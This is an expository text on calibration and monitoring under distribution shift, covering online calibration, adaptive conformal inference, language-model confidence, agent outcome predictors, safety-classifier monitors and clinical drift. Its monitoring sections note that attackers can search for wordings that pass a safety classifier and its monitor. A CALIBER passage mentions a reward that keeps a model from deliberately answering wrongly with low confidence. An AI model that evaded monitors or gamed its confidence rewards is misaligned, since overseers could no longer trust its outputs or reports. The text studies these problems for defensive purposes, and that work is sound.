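A hospital that collects biopsy results can use them to correct the model as well as test it. If patients given an 80% chance of disease have it 60% of the time, the hospital can start reporting 60% instead. Some methods make a correction after every outcome, and their guarantees hold under any distribution shift. Using such a method might seem to make both an offline study and a monitor unnecessary.

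### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. They prove that a forecaster who can randomize forecasts can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever outcomes the opponent picks.

If the forecaster doesn't randomize, an opponent who chooses the weather can make the forecasts badly calibrated by having it rain on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then more than 50 points too low, and every other forecast is at least 50 points too high, so the ECE is at least 0.5. The forecaster can avoid this by tossing a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. The opponent may know the method and the whole history, but must choose the weather before the toss and so can't match it to the forecast.

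Hart's proof first supposes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. The forecaster then only needs to announce each day's probability of rain, rounded to a grid, so every opposing strategy has a good reply. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single randomised strategy does well against all of them. After N³ outcomes, the expected ECE of this strategy is at most 1/N. For 10,000 outcomes, N can be 21, which gives a bound of 4.8 percentage points.

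The proof does not construct the strategy, but Foster and Hart (2021) give a simple one in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. For each probability on a grid, the forecaster keeps a tally of actual cases minus predicted cases. Suppose 20 patients were given 30% and 8 of them had the disease, 2 more than predicted. Another 20 were given 40% and 5 had it, 3 fewer than predicted. The next patient gets 30% with probability 3/5 and 40% with probability 2/5, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the two tallies. If that patient is sick, a forecast of 30% would worsen its tally from +2 to +2.7, while a forecast of 40% would improve its tally from −3 to −2.4. If the patient is healthy, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel in both cases.

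Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because it corrects the past record without predicting anything. The forecaster never looks at the scan. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish an expert from someone who knows nothing about the data.

### An outcome after every forecast

The guarantee differs from that of an offline study in what it assumes and in what it describes.

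| | Offline study | Online calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the cases | They all come from one fixed distribution | None |
| Outcomes needed | One sample, before use | One after every forecast |
| What the guarantee describes | A fixed model, on any later cases from that distribution | The record of the forecasts made so far |

The second row is a serious obstacle for the scan model, because biopsy results take six weeks and many patients never have a biopsy. Online calibration also needs more outcomes than offline calibration. An offline learner can reach a calibration error of ε with about 1/ε² outcomes, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* notes that an online learner cannot match this rate.

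The opponent must also not see the random draw. This condition can fail in a hospital. If doctors give an effective treatment to everyone with a forecast of at least 50%, the disease develops only in patients with forecasts below 50%, as in the rain example, and randomising no longer helps. Foster and Hart propose a weaker property, *continuous calibration*, which pools nearby forecasts. If a forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%, and the event happens only after the 49.9% forecasts, each value is wrong by about 50 points. The pooled forecasts are still accurate, because the event happens half the time overall. Forecasts can achieve this property without randomness, even when people react to them.

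### Adaptive conformal inference

Many applications need a set of possible outcomes more than a probability. Split conformal prediction provides such sets, but its guarantee requires the population to stay the same. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove this requirement by adjusting the sets after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, for instance 10%, and α_t the working rate for output t. The method, ACI, updates the working rate by

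α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005. Each hit then raises the working rate by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The model that predicts a fall in blood pressure has 1,000 past errors. At a working rate of 10%, the margin is the 900th smallest error.

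| Patient | Working rate | Margin: rank among the 1,000 errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 900th | hit |
| 2 | 10.05% | 900th | miss |
| 3 | 9.60% | 904th | miss |
| 4 | 9.15% | 909th | hit |
| 5 | 9.20% | 908th | |

If the working rate drops below 0, the method reports the whole range of outcomes, which can't miss, so the rate goes back up. If it rises above 1, the method reports an empty set, which always misses, so the rate comes back down. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total movement is γ times the sum of all the terms α − err_t, that sum is bounded too, and after T outputs

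| observed miss rate − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ).

For 10,000 outputs, with α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/50 = 0.0181, so the miss rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8% for any data. After 1,000 outputs the bound is 18 percentage points, which is nearly useless. A step size of 0.05 would tighten the bound for 10,000 outputs to 0.2 points, but each miss would then move the working rate by 4.5 points, and the width of the intervals would vary greatly.

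Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of 12 stocks. It kept coverage near 90% on all of them, while a fixed working rate clearly failed to do so on at least four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted county vote totals for the 2020 US election, with the counties ordered by time zone to imitate election night. Unlike ACI's coverage, the fixed method's coverage fell sharply whenever a new time zone began to report.

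A fixed threshold can also become too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on limiting the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, set a threshold using short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8% against a target of 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. ACI brought coverage back to 90.0%.

None of this makes the model's probabilities calibrated. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which every patient's risk is 50%. Predicting 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but sets with 90% coverage must contain both answers for at least 80% of patients. Coverage can be right while the probabilities are wrong. In the clinic with label shift, half the patients given a 20% chance of disease were sick. ACI can add "disease" to enough of their sets to reach 90% coverage, but the doctor still sees a probability of 20%.

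### What a strict guarantee costs

Later work has tried to remove the step size and reduce the swings. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) introduces UP-OCP, a method with no step size to tune. It treats hits and misses as the returns of two imaginary stocks and chooses the width of each interval with a method for dividing money between them. In experiments on real and simulated data, UP-OCP gave a consistently better trade-off between coverage and interval width than earlier online methods.

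Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, examine the drawback of the guarantee when no shift has occurred. With sets that have exactly 90% coverage, the number of misses in a million independent outputs has a standard deviation of 300. ACI with γ = 0.005 always keeps the total within 181 of its target. It can do this only by correcting for chance, widening the sets after a run of misses and narrowing them after a run of hits, even though the population hasn't changed.

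To measure the cost, Gui and colleagues add up, over T outputs, how far the true chance of coverage strays from the target. For split conformal prediction on an unchanging population, this total grows like √T. They then require the observed miss rate to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on every possible sequence. The smallest achievable total grows like

T^max(1/2, β),

so the requirement costs nothing extra, apart from constant factors, as long as β is at most 1/2. Beyond that point, a tighter limit on the long-run rate makes the individual sets less reliable. ACI with shrinking steps does worse than necessary, with a total that grows like T^((1+β)/2). At β = 1/2 and 10,000 outputs, that is 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constants. The best rate comes from a simple combination, which runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the long-run limit would otherwise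 be broken. For a hospital that expects long quiet periods, this seems a better default than ACI with a constant step.

### Why the hospital still has to check

A long-run average can hide a very bad period. Suppose blood pressure becomes unusually easy to predict and ACI's intervals contain 1,000 outcomes in a row. The working rate climbs from 10% to 60%, and the intervals become very narrow. If the patients then change, ACI can miss 134 times in a row before the working rate falls below zero. The miss rate over all 1,134 patients is still 11.8%, close to the 10% target.

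Online calibration has the same weakness in a worse form, because new errors can improve the calibration record by offsetting old ones, just as errors at two hospitals can cancel when their data are pooled. If a model's 30% predictions were ten points too high last year and are ten points too low for the same number of patients this year, they will look perfectly calibrated over the two years combined.

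ACI, like split conformal prediction, controls only average coverage across patients. Even when coverage looks fine in every period, its intervals could miss the true value for every patient in a small group, such as children.

The outputs can also be useless. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that a method that always reports the whole range of outcomes achieves coverage. Reporting the whole range for nine patients and an empty set for the tenth gives a miss rate of exactly 10%. A good method can have a milder version of this problem when its underlying model is failing. ACI widens the intervals to keep coverage at 90%, so monitoring coverage alone would not reveal the failure, and the hospital has to monitor the width as well.

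Gibbs and Candès developed adaptive conformal inference (ACI) for settings where each outcome arrives before the next prediction, and they left delayed outcomes as an open problem. ACI's guarantee also covers only cases whose outcomes are observed, so if only the sickest-looking patients have a biopsy, it covers only those patients.

### Calibration without losing skill

*Calibeating* answers the objection about useless outputs. Foster and Hart start from an existing forecaster and replace each forecast with the frequency of the event over the previous times the forecaster gave that value. If it has rained on 40% of the days so far with a forecast of 70%, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. The new forecasts still depend on how the original forecaster sorts the days.

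The name means beating a forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration error. If the forecaster uses N different values over t outcomes, the corrected forecasts have a Brier score of at most

refinement part of the original score + N( ln(t/N) + 1 ) / t,

for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes. The scan model in the first section used three values and had a Brier score of 0.165, of which 0.145 was refinement. If the same proportions held for 10,000 patients, the last term would be 0.003 and the corrected score at most 0.148. The simple rule doesn't guarantee that the new forecasts are themselves calibrated, but Foster and Hart give a randomised version that does.

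The labels in this method need not be probabilities, so the hospital could treat "80% and over 70 years old" as a separate label. This protects only a limited number of groups, though. With ten probabilities and 20 groups there are 200 labels, and the last term grows to about 0.1, which is too large to be useful. Online methods for multicalibration handle long lists of groups better. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that multicalibration, unlike plain calibration, needs no more outcomes online than offline, up to logarithmic factors.

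Calibeating is also slow to follow a shift. Suppose 60% of the first 1,000 patients with a forecast of 80% have the disease, and 90% of the next 1,000 do because pathologists have changed its definition. The corrected forecast is 60% when the change begins and rises only to 75% after all 2,000 patients. The theorem allows this because its benchmark is the best single replacement for each forecast value over the whole period.

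A guarantee over shorter windows would address such delays. Gibbs and Candès pursued this in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) by running several copies of ACI with different step sizes and combining them according to the data. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes the method as guaranteeing coverage over all windows of a given width. The method requires mild smoothness assumptions and allows some bias in the long-run rate. Each window must still contain enough outcomes for a meaningful average, so the method cannot guard against a shift that harms the next 20 patients.

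### What happens to the offline study?

Each update to a model produces a different model from the one studied offline. Foster and Hart call the result of their correction "a new forecasting procedure". How much of the offline study still applies depends on what the update changes.

ACI changes only the threshold for the sets and leaves the model's probabilities the same, so the ECE measured on the reference distribution remains valid. The hospital can prepare for the updates by measuring coverage at many thresholds in the original study.

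Calibeating changes the probabilities but not how the model groups patients. Patients who had the same value before an update still have the same value after it, so the study's refinement score remains valid for the reference distribution as long as different groups keep different values. The study's calibration result does not remain valid, because it depends on the values themselves. In the table of twenty scans, 60% of the patients given 80% had the disease. A period with sicker patients might move their corrected value to 75%, which would be 15 points too high if the study's population returned.

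Retraining can also change the sorting, and then the old result guarantees nothing about the new model. The hospital can keep the study's scans and biopsy results and test each new version on them, provided the updates use only other patients' outcomes. This shows whether the model still works for the original population, but not whether it works for the current one. The chance that at least one bound is wrong grows as more versions are tested, as it does with separate certificates. If the hospital keeps only the updates that score well, the sample also gradually starts to act as training data.

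An update that improves calibration can also do harm if users have already learned to correct for the model's errors. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose demand forecasts were not calibrated, so the team placing orders had learned to buy more than forecast. The retailer then switched to a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, and lost money until the team adjusted. Similarly, a doctor who has learned to subtract 20 points when the scan model gives 80% may still subtract them after the model is corrected to give 60%.

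## How do the two approaches work for language models?

The hospital's scan model gives a probability with every output, but a language model gives text, so anyone checking its calibration must first get a confidence score from it. The three common ways of doing this can give quite different scores for the same answer. A calibration result therefore applies only to the model and the method used to measure its confidence.

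### Where does the confidence come from?

A language model writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The measure of confidence that takes the least computation uses these *token probabilities*. In a multiple-choice test, this confidence is the probability of the letter the model chooses. For a longer answer, researchers usually take the geometric mean over the tokens, so that long answers don't automatically get low values. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% have a geometric mean of 71%.

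The probability a language model gives an answer depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a probability of 60%, "It's Canberra" 30% and "Sydney" 10%. The first answer then gets a confidence of 60%, although the two answers that name Canberra have a combined probability of 90%.

Reasoning causes a different problem, encountered in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C gets a probability close to 1, whether or not it is correct. Token probabilities are also not always available. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 provided none, and GPT-4o provided them only for the five most likely tokens.

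The second way is to ask the model for a percentage. This *stated confidence* works with any model, but models often round the number. In one of the study's tests, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from models that reason at length before answering. Rounding makes calibration easier to measure, because the same values recur.

The third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If 80 of 100 further answers match the first, the model's confidence in the first answer is 80%. Answers can match even if they are worded differently, as long as there is a way to recognise equivalent ones. This method takes many times the computation of asking once, and it fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

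*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared these measures on nine open models and five collections of maths and general-knowledge questions. The last column gives the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

| Source of confidence | Average ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
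|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 19.7% | 65.5% |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 29.6% | 62.2% |
| Stated confidence | 26.8% | 63.5% |
| Agreement across 100 answers | 9.0% | 83.6% |

Agreement was clearly the best. Stated confidence did slightly better than the token probabilities of the final answer. Michael and colleagues found the same in most of their comparisons, which used GPT-4o and two Llama models.

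### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest of these offline studies and published their analysis plan in advance. They gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence each time. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

The average hides errors in both directions. The following figures average the study's results over the 11 models.

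| Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| Judging a supplied answer (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

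Psychologists have called this pattern in people the *hard-easy effect* since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. When questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does, so the gap between them grows. When questions get easier, accuracy overtakes confidence.

The six sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which they could change difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. It guesses his age at death and states how sure it is that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance. If the guess is k and the allowed margin is r, the chance is

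Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person reaches age i and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. Because the tables supply the true probability, the researchers could check each stated probability on its own.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

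The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, with an average ECE of 3.7% against 15.0%. Their guesses were hardly more accurate, with an average 54.2% chance of being right, compared with 52.8% for the chat models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. Claude Haiku 3 was an extreme case, because its confidence barely changed with difficulty. Its overconfidence rose by almost a full percentage point for every point by which the best achievable chance fell.

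Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. A language model that graded the written reasoning found strong evidence of this in 71% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% from DeepSeek-R1. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 4.0% and showed such evidence in only one of 751 answers. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues removed every answer that showed any sign of memory.

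The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for a current model. The pattern is more likely to hold than the exact percentages, and it appears again, in a severe form, in a 2026 test of two Cohere models, described below.

Because of the hard-easy effect, a model's calibration during use can differ from what an offline study measured, even if the model hasn't changed. On LifeEval, the same models are on average 25 points overconfident on the one-year questions and 12 points underconfident on the 20-year questions. If users switch from one group of questions to the other, that is covariate shift, because the chance of success on each question stays the same. Lowering every confidence by a fixed amount would improve calibration on the one-year questions but worsen it on the 20-year questions.

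Difficulty also depends on the model, so a tester can't just label questions as hard or easy. On the logic puzzles, four models got 95% to 97% right and the other seven got 29% to 45%. Those seven still had average confidences between 64% and 90%. GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. Only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, but gaps that large aren't due to chance.

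### Does calibration carry over to new questions?

Training can make stated confidence much better, at least on questions like those in the training data. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving a problem of this kind, and after answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right.

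Training scores the model's first and second confidence against different targets. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. On each attempt, a first confidence of p earns a reward of 1 − (p − 0.75)², where 0.75 is the success rate over the eight attempts. A second confidence of p earns 1 − (p − c)², where c is 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. These rewards are based on the Brier score, so the model earns the most on average by reporting honest probabilities. A separate reward for correct answers stops the model from deliberately giving wrong answers with low confidence.

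Finlay and colleagues trained two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They tested the final confidence on new maths problems and on three very different collections: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts).

| Test questions | Correct after training (7B, 30B) | ECE before and after, 7B | ECE before and after, 30B |
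|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78%, 82% | 20.8%, 2.8% | 13.7%, 2.2% |
| GPQA | 38%, 58% | 41.9%, 9.3% | 24.8%, 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 63%, 57% | 27.6%, 8.2% | 29.8%, 11.1% |
| SimpleQA | 5%, 5% | 72.0%, 29.6% | 88.7%, 39.9% |

Calibration improved on every test, including those on subjects the training didn't cover. But an offline study on maths alone would have found an ECE of 2% or 3%, while the ECE for obscure facts was more than ten times as high. The maths figures are also slightly too low, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

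A low ECE on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In one comparison method, the model was asked for its confidence only before reasoning. With the larger model, this method had an ECE of 2.3% on maths, almost the best in the study. But the model gave right and wrong answers nearly the same confidence, so its confidence mostly reflected its average accuracy of 83%. ECE rose to 19% on GPQA, where accuracy was 61%, and to 76% on SimpleQA, where accuracy was 5%.

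Zollo and colleagues tested a cheaper approach that needs no right answers at all. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect several hundred questions, have the model answer each one twice, and record whether the two answers agree.
2. Give each first answer a score, such as its token probability.
3. Use isotonic regression to turn the score into the expected rate of agreement.
4. In use, generate one answer, compute its score and report the corresponding rate.

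A single pair of answers gives very little information about one question, but averaging pairs over many questions with similar scores gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model's two answers agree. The method has a distribution-free guarantee for the agreement rate, but not for accuracy.

The table shows average ECEs. The second and third rows give the results when this recalibration is applied to token probabilities and to a score learned from the model's internal state, respectively.

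| | Maths, same source | Maths, other source | General knowledge, same source | General knowledge, other source | Maths in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 10.2% | 10.1% | 29.3% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| Recalibrated token probabilities | 4.5% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 18.0% | 8.1% |
| Recalibrated learned score | 4.6% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 15.7% | 7.6% |

In tests across eight languages, the method was fitted on some languages, such as the Romance ones, and kept much of its gain on the others. The gain disappeared when the method was fitted on one collection of maths problems and tested on another, and recalibrated token probabilities did worse than raw ones. The practical remedy is to refit the method on the new questions, which requires only two answers to each question and no labels.

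Some applications use a language model to choose from a fixed list, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small models in this role. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had an ECE of 8.4% on familiar tasks and 40.0% on bank customers' messages, which it had to sort into 77 categories. Fine-tuning and temperature scaling on the familiar tasks reduced these figures to 3.8% and 12.8%.

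The researchers also let the models abstain, using thresholds meant to keep the error rate among answered cases below 10%. When the threshold applied to the model's highest probability, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests under shift for a smaller Qwen3 model and in 5 of 27 for the 4-billion-parameter one. A learned score that also used the margin between the top two options and the number of options reduced these counts to 5 and 3. The worst failures came when the researchers removed the correct option, so every answer was wrong. Their full system still answered about 60% of those cases.

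### Does it carry over to a new agent?

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. Long runs are expensive, so an operator may want a second model to predict early on whether a run will succeed, and stop it once the prediction is confident enough. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) checked whether such a predictor stays calibrated on an agent it has never seen.

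Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He trained the predictor on nine agents, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each agent. A run stopped as soon as the predictor's confidence in success or failure reached 95%. Across all agents, predictions of success had an average confidence of 96.6%, and 94.6% were correct. For the agent built on GPT-5 mini, only 78% were correct.

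Part of such a gap can come from label shift, because agents differ in how often they succeed. Cao corrected for this using each agent's true success rate, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. Three gaps of at least 10 points remained, and two of them persisted when Cao also changed the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold. In those two, the predictor was about 14 points too confident that GPT-5 mini would succeed and 11 points too confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail.

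Most agents had no such problem. When one predictor scored two unseen agents, its calibration gaps for them typically differed by only 2 points for success and 4 points for failure. The two persistent gaps did not reappear on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, but the evidence there is limited because the predictor never confidently forecast success for GPT-5 mini and made only 45 forecasts of failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

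Cao advises checking calibration directly on each new agent before relying on early stopping. The check is practical for gaps of this size because, by the formula for a single band, about 138 completed runs with confident predictions are enough to measure a success rate near 90% to within five points.

### Monitoring an answer as the model writes it

A monitor can also check a single answer as it is being written and stop it early. The outcome isn't known yet, so the monitor relies on a *verifier*, a second model that scores the text so far. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple monitor that raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold.

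The threshold comes from an offline sample of labelled answers. With 99 good answers and a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them, because (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) is 10%. Conformal prediction uses the same counting argument. Repeated checking doesn't raise the false alarm rate, because an answer counts as flagged if its score drops below the threshold at any step. The limit depends on new answers coming from the same population as the sample.

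Schirmer and colleagues compared the simple threshold with monitors based on e-processes, which learn from the sample how scores develop in good and bad answers. The first test used step-by-step solutions to maths problems by two models, one right 90% of the time and the other 26%. The e-process monitors caught somewhat more of the wrong solutions, but later than the simple threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through a solution. One of the e-process monitors exceeded its false-alarm limit on the weaker model when the limit was 5% or 10%, probably because its guarantee relies on probabilities that it has to estimate.

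The comparison of delays may favour the simple monitor, since each monitor's average covers only the solutions it caught. If the others also caught harder cases, those would lengthen their averages. Even so, the threshold needs no model beyond the verifier, and an operator can set it to limit missed failures instead of false alarms, which the e-process monitors don't allow.

The choice of verifier affected the results more than the choice of statistical method. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors that used a verifier trained on mathematical reasoning caught over 90% of the weaker model's wrong solutions. Monitors that used the model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, caught about half. In tests on harmful conversations, a verifier trained for that kind of data caught nearly all the harmful outputs, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than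 80%.

### Monitoring a safety classifier

Many services use a *safety classifier*, a model that scores how likely a user's request is to be harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that watches for shifts in these scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream, and raises an alarm when the largest difference between their cumulative distributions exceeds a limit. Leong set the limit by running the monitor on 50 streams without a shift.

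The experiment used four classifiers and five kinds of shift, with 800 streams in all. Each stream had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of the streams, counting only cases where it raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, detection took an average of 39.7 requests, ranging from about 24 for the easiest combination of classifier and shift to 94 for the hardest.

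These figures don't show that the monitor detects failing classifiers. The shifted requests were mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would give them higher scores and set off the alarm. In one of the five shifts, the software truncated long texts, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 requests, and the monitor reacted to that shift too. An alarm means that the traffic has changed, and someone still has to label a sample to find out whether the classifier works on the new traffic.

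Saeed and colleagues built an alarm with the same limitation. It compares how often a model chooses each option in a window of 50 cases with how often it usually does. The alarm detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how common each correct answer was, which confidence-based detectors had missed, but those changes did little harm to accuracy or calibration in their tests.

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt its conformal prediction sets by reweighting the old labelled data to resemble the new requests. For three of the four classifiers, this failed without any warning. The model that estimates the weights separated old requests from new ones perfectly, so every old request got the minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. For one kind of shift, compressing the classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers raised coverage by 33 percentage points for the classifier Llama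 Guard and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure the recovery for the other shifts. The old labelled data were all harmless and the new requests all counted as harmful, so this wasn't the covariate shift the method is designed for.

False alarms became 5.4 times as common when the monitor ran on a realistic mixture of traffic, unless Leong first recalibrated it on similar traffic. A monitor therefore needs its own offline study, using data similar to the traffic it will monitor.

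Monitors can also fail while appearing to work normally. Some services use a reasoning model as the safety classifier and limit the length of its replies to save money. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. Software that replaces an empty reply with a default score would record these failures as ordinary results.

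Deliberate attacks are even harder to detect than accidental shifts, because someone who wants to get a harmful request past a classifier can search for wording that neither the classifier nor its monitor flags. Detection rates measured on accidental shifts don't apply to inputs chosen to avoid detection.

### Who decides whether an answer is right?

All these checks eventually need outcomes, and much of what language models write can't be definitively marked right or wrong. A maths problem has one right answer, but a summary or a piece of medical advice can be partly right, or right for only some readers. Even short answers can be hard to score. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies along the lines of "maybe" because they had no rule for them.

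A common substitute is a *model grader*, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct. Finlay and colleagues used one for TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and Schirmer and colleagues used one to compare solutions with the reference answers. Grading is fairly easy when the grader has a reference answer, but otherwise it has to work out the correct answer itself.

A grader's mistakes can look like miscalibration. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Among answers with 80% confidence, the grader accepts 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%, so the model looks calibrated. Among answers with 40% confidence, it accepts 50%, so the model looks ten points underconfident. On a test as hard as SimpleQA, where 5% of the answers are right, the grader would accept 24%.

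The operator can correct for this with the two acceptance rates, just as the clinic estimated its disease rate under label shift. The true frequency is

(observed rate − 20%) / (95% − 20%),

which gives 40% for an observed rate of 50%. To find the acceptance rates, people have to grade a random sample of the same answers, and the sample has to be large enough to measure both. The rates may also differ between confidence bands, for instance if a grader is more easily fooled by wrong answers that sound certain. In that case each band needs its own sample.

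If the grader reports a probability instead of a verdict, that probability also needs calibrating. Saeed and colleagues cite research in which model graders were overconfident, and another study in which graders made mistakes on the same cases as the smaller models they were meant to back up. Shared mistakes are the most serious problem, because the grader then confirms the confident errors that the check should find.

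### When the provider changes the model

Many organisations use a language model hosted by a provider, and the provider can replace it with a new version. A calibration study done before the change then describes a model no longer in use, even if the questions are the same.

An update that improves a model's answers can worsen its calibration. In the experiments by Finlay and colleagues, ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers raised the smaller model's accuracy on GPQA from 36% to 39% and its ECE from 42% to 61%. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found the same tendency when they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 on science questions and trained two image classifiers. Calibration error was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Neither study followed a commercial provider's updates, but both show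 that better accuracy is not evidence that a model is still well calibrated.

As with the hospital's retrained model, the obvious safeguard is to test every new version on a fixed labelled set before switching. Saeed and colleagues automate part of this for models they retrain themselves. Their system accepts an update only if the updated model answers significantly more new questions correctly and loses no more than five points of accuracy on old ones. Both conditions concern accuracy, so an update like the one that raised ECE on GPQA could pass. An organisation that relies on the model's confidence should add a limit on calibration error, measured with the same source of confidence it uses in practice.

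## How do medicine and aviation combine the two?

A model can lose calibration even if nobody updates it, because the cases it receives and the people who handle them change. Hospitals learn many outcomes within days or weeks, so they can compare recent predictions with results and correct the model. Aircraft systems have to respond within seconds, so designers specify in advance the conditions in which a model works and add a monitor that detects when the aircraft leaves them.

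### Drift after validation

EuroSCORE, a model from 1999, predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. Patients' outcomes improved so quickly that it soon went out of date, but its successor did not appear until 13 years later. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses EuroSCORE as an example of *calibration drift*, in which predicted and observed rates diverge over time. The developers of QRISK, which predicts the risk of heart attack and stroke, update it every year.

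Drift can begin before a model goes into use. Suppose the share of a hospital's patients with a disease rises steadily from 10% to 20% over five years, and the hospital fits a model to all five years of data. The model's predictions average 15%, which was correct midway through the period but is five points too low on the first day of use. An offline study on a random part of the same data would not reveal this error.

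*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months in one large healthcare organisation, which left the models and their decision thresholds unchanged. The table gives each model's calibration slope, which is ideally 1. "Ranking" is the chance that a patient who had the predicted event was given a higher probability than one who didn't.

| What the model predicts | Slope at validation | Slope in the first six months | Slope afterwards | Ranking at validation, afterwards | Wait for outcomes |
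|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 82%, 78% | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 80%, 75% | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 84%, 82% | 2–8 weeks |
| An adverse outcome, from scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 86%, 79% | 7–30 days |

A slope of 0.71 means that if the intensive-care model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differ only about fivefold. In the intensive-care and sepsis models, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while ranking had dropped by only one percentage point, so a hospital that tracked only ranking would have noticed the problem late. The scan-based model is an exception, because its ranking fell the most and its slope the least. The study covers four anonymous systems from one organisation, so it shows that such drift happens but not how common it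 is.

### Checking the last 2,000 patients

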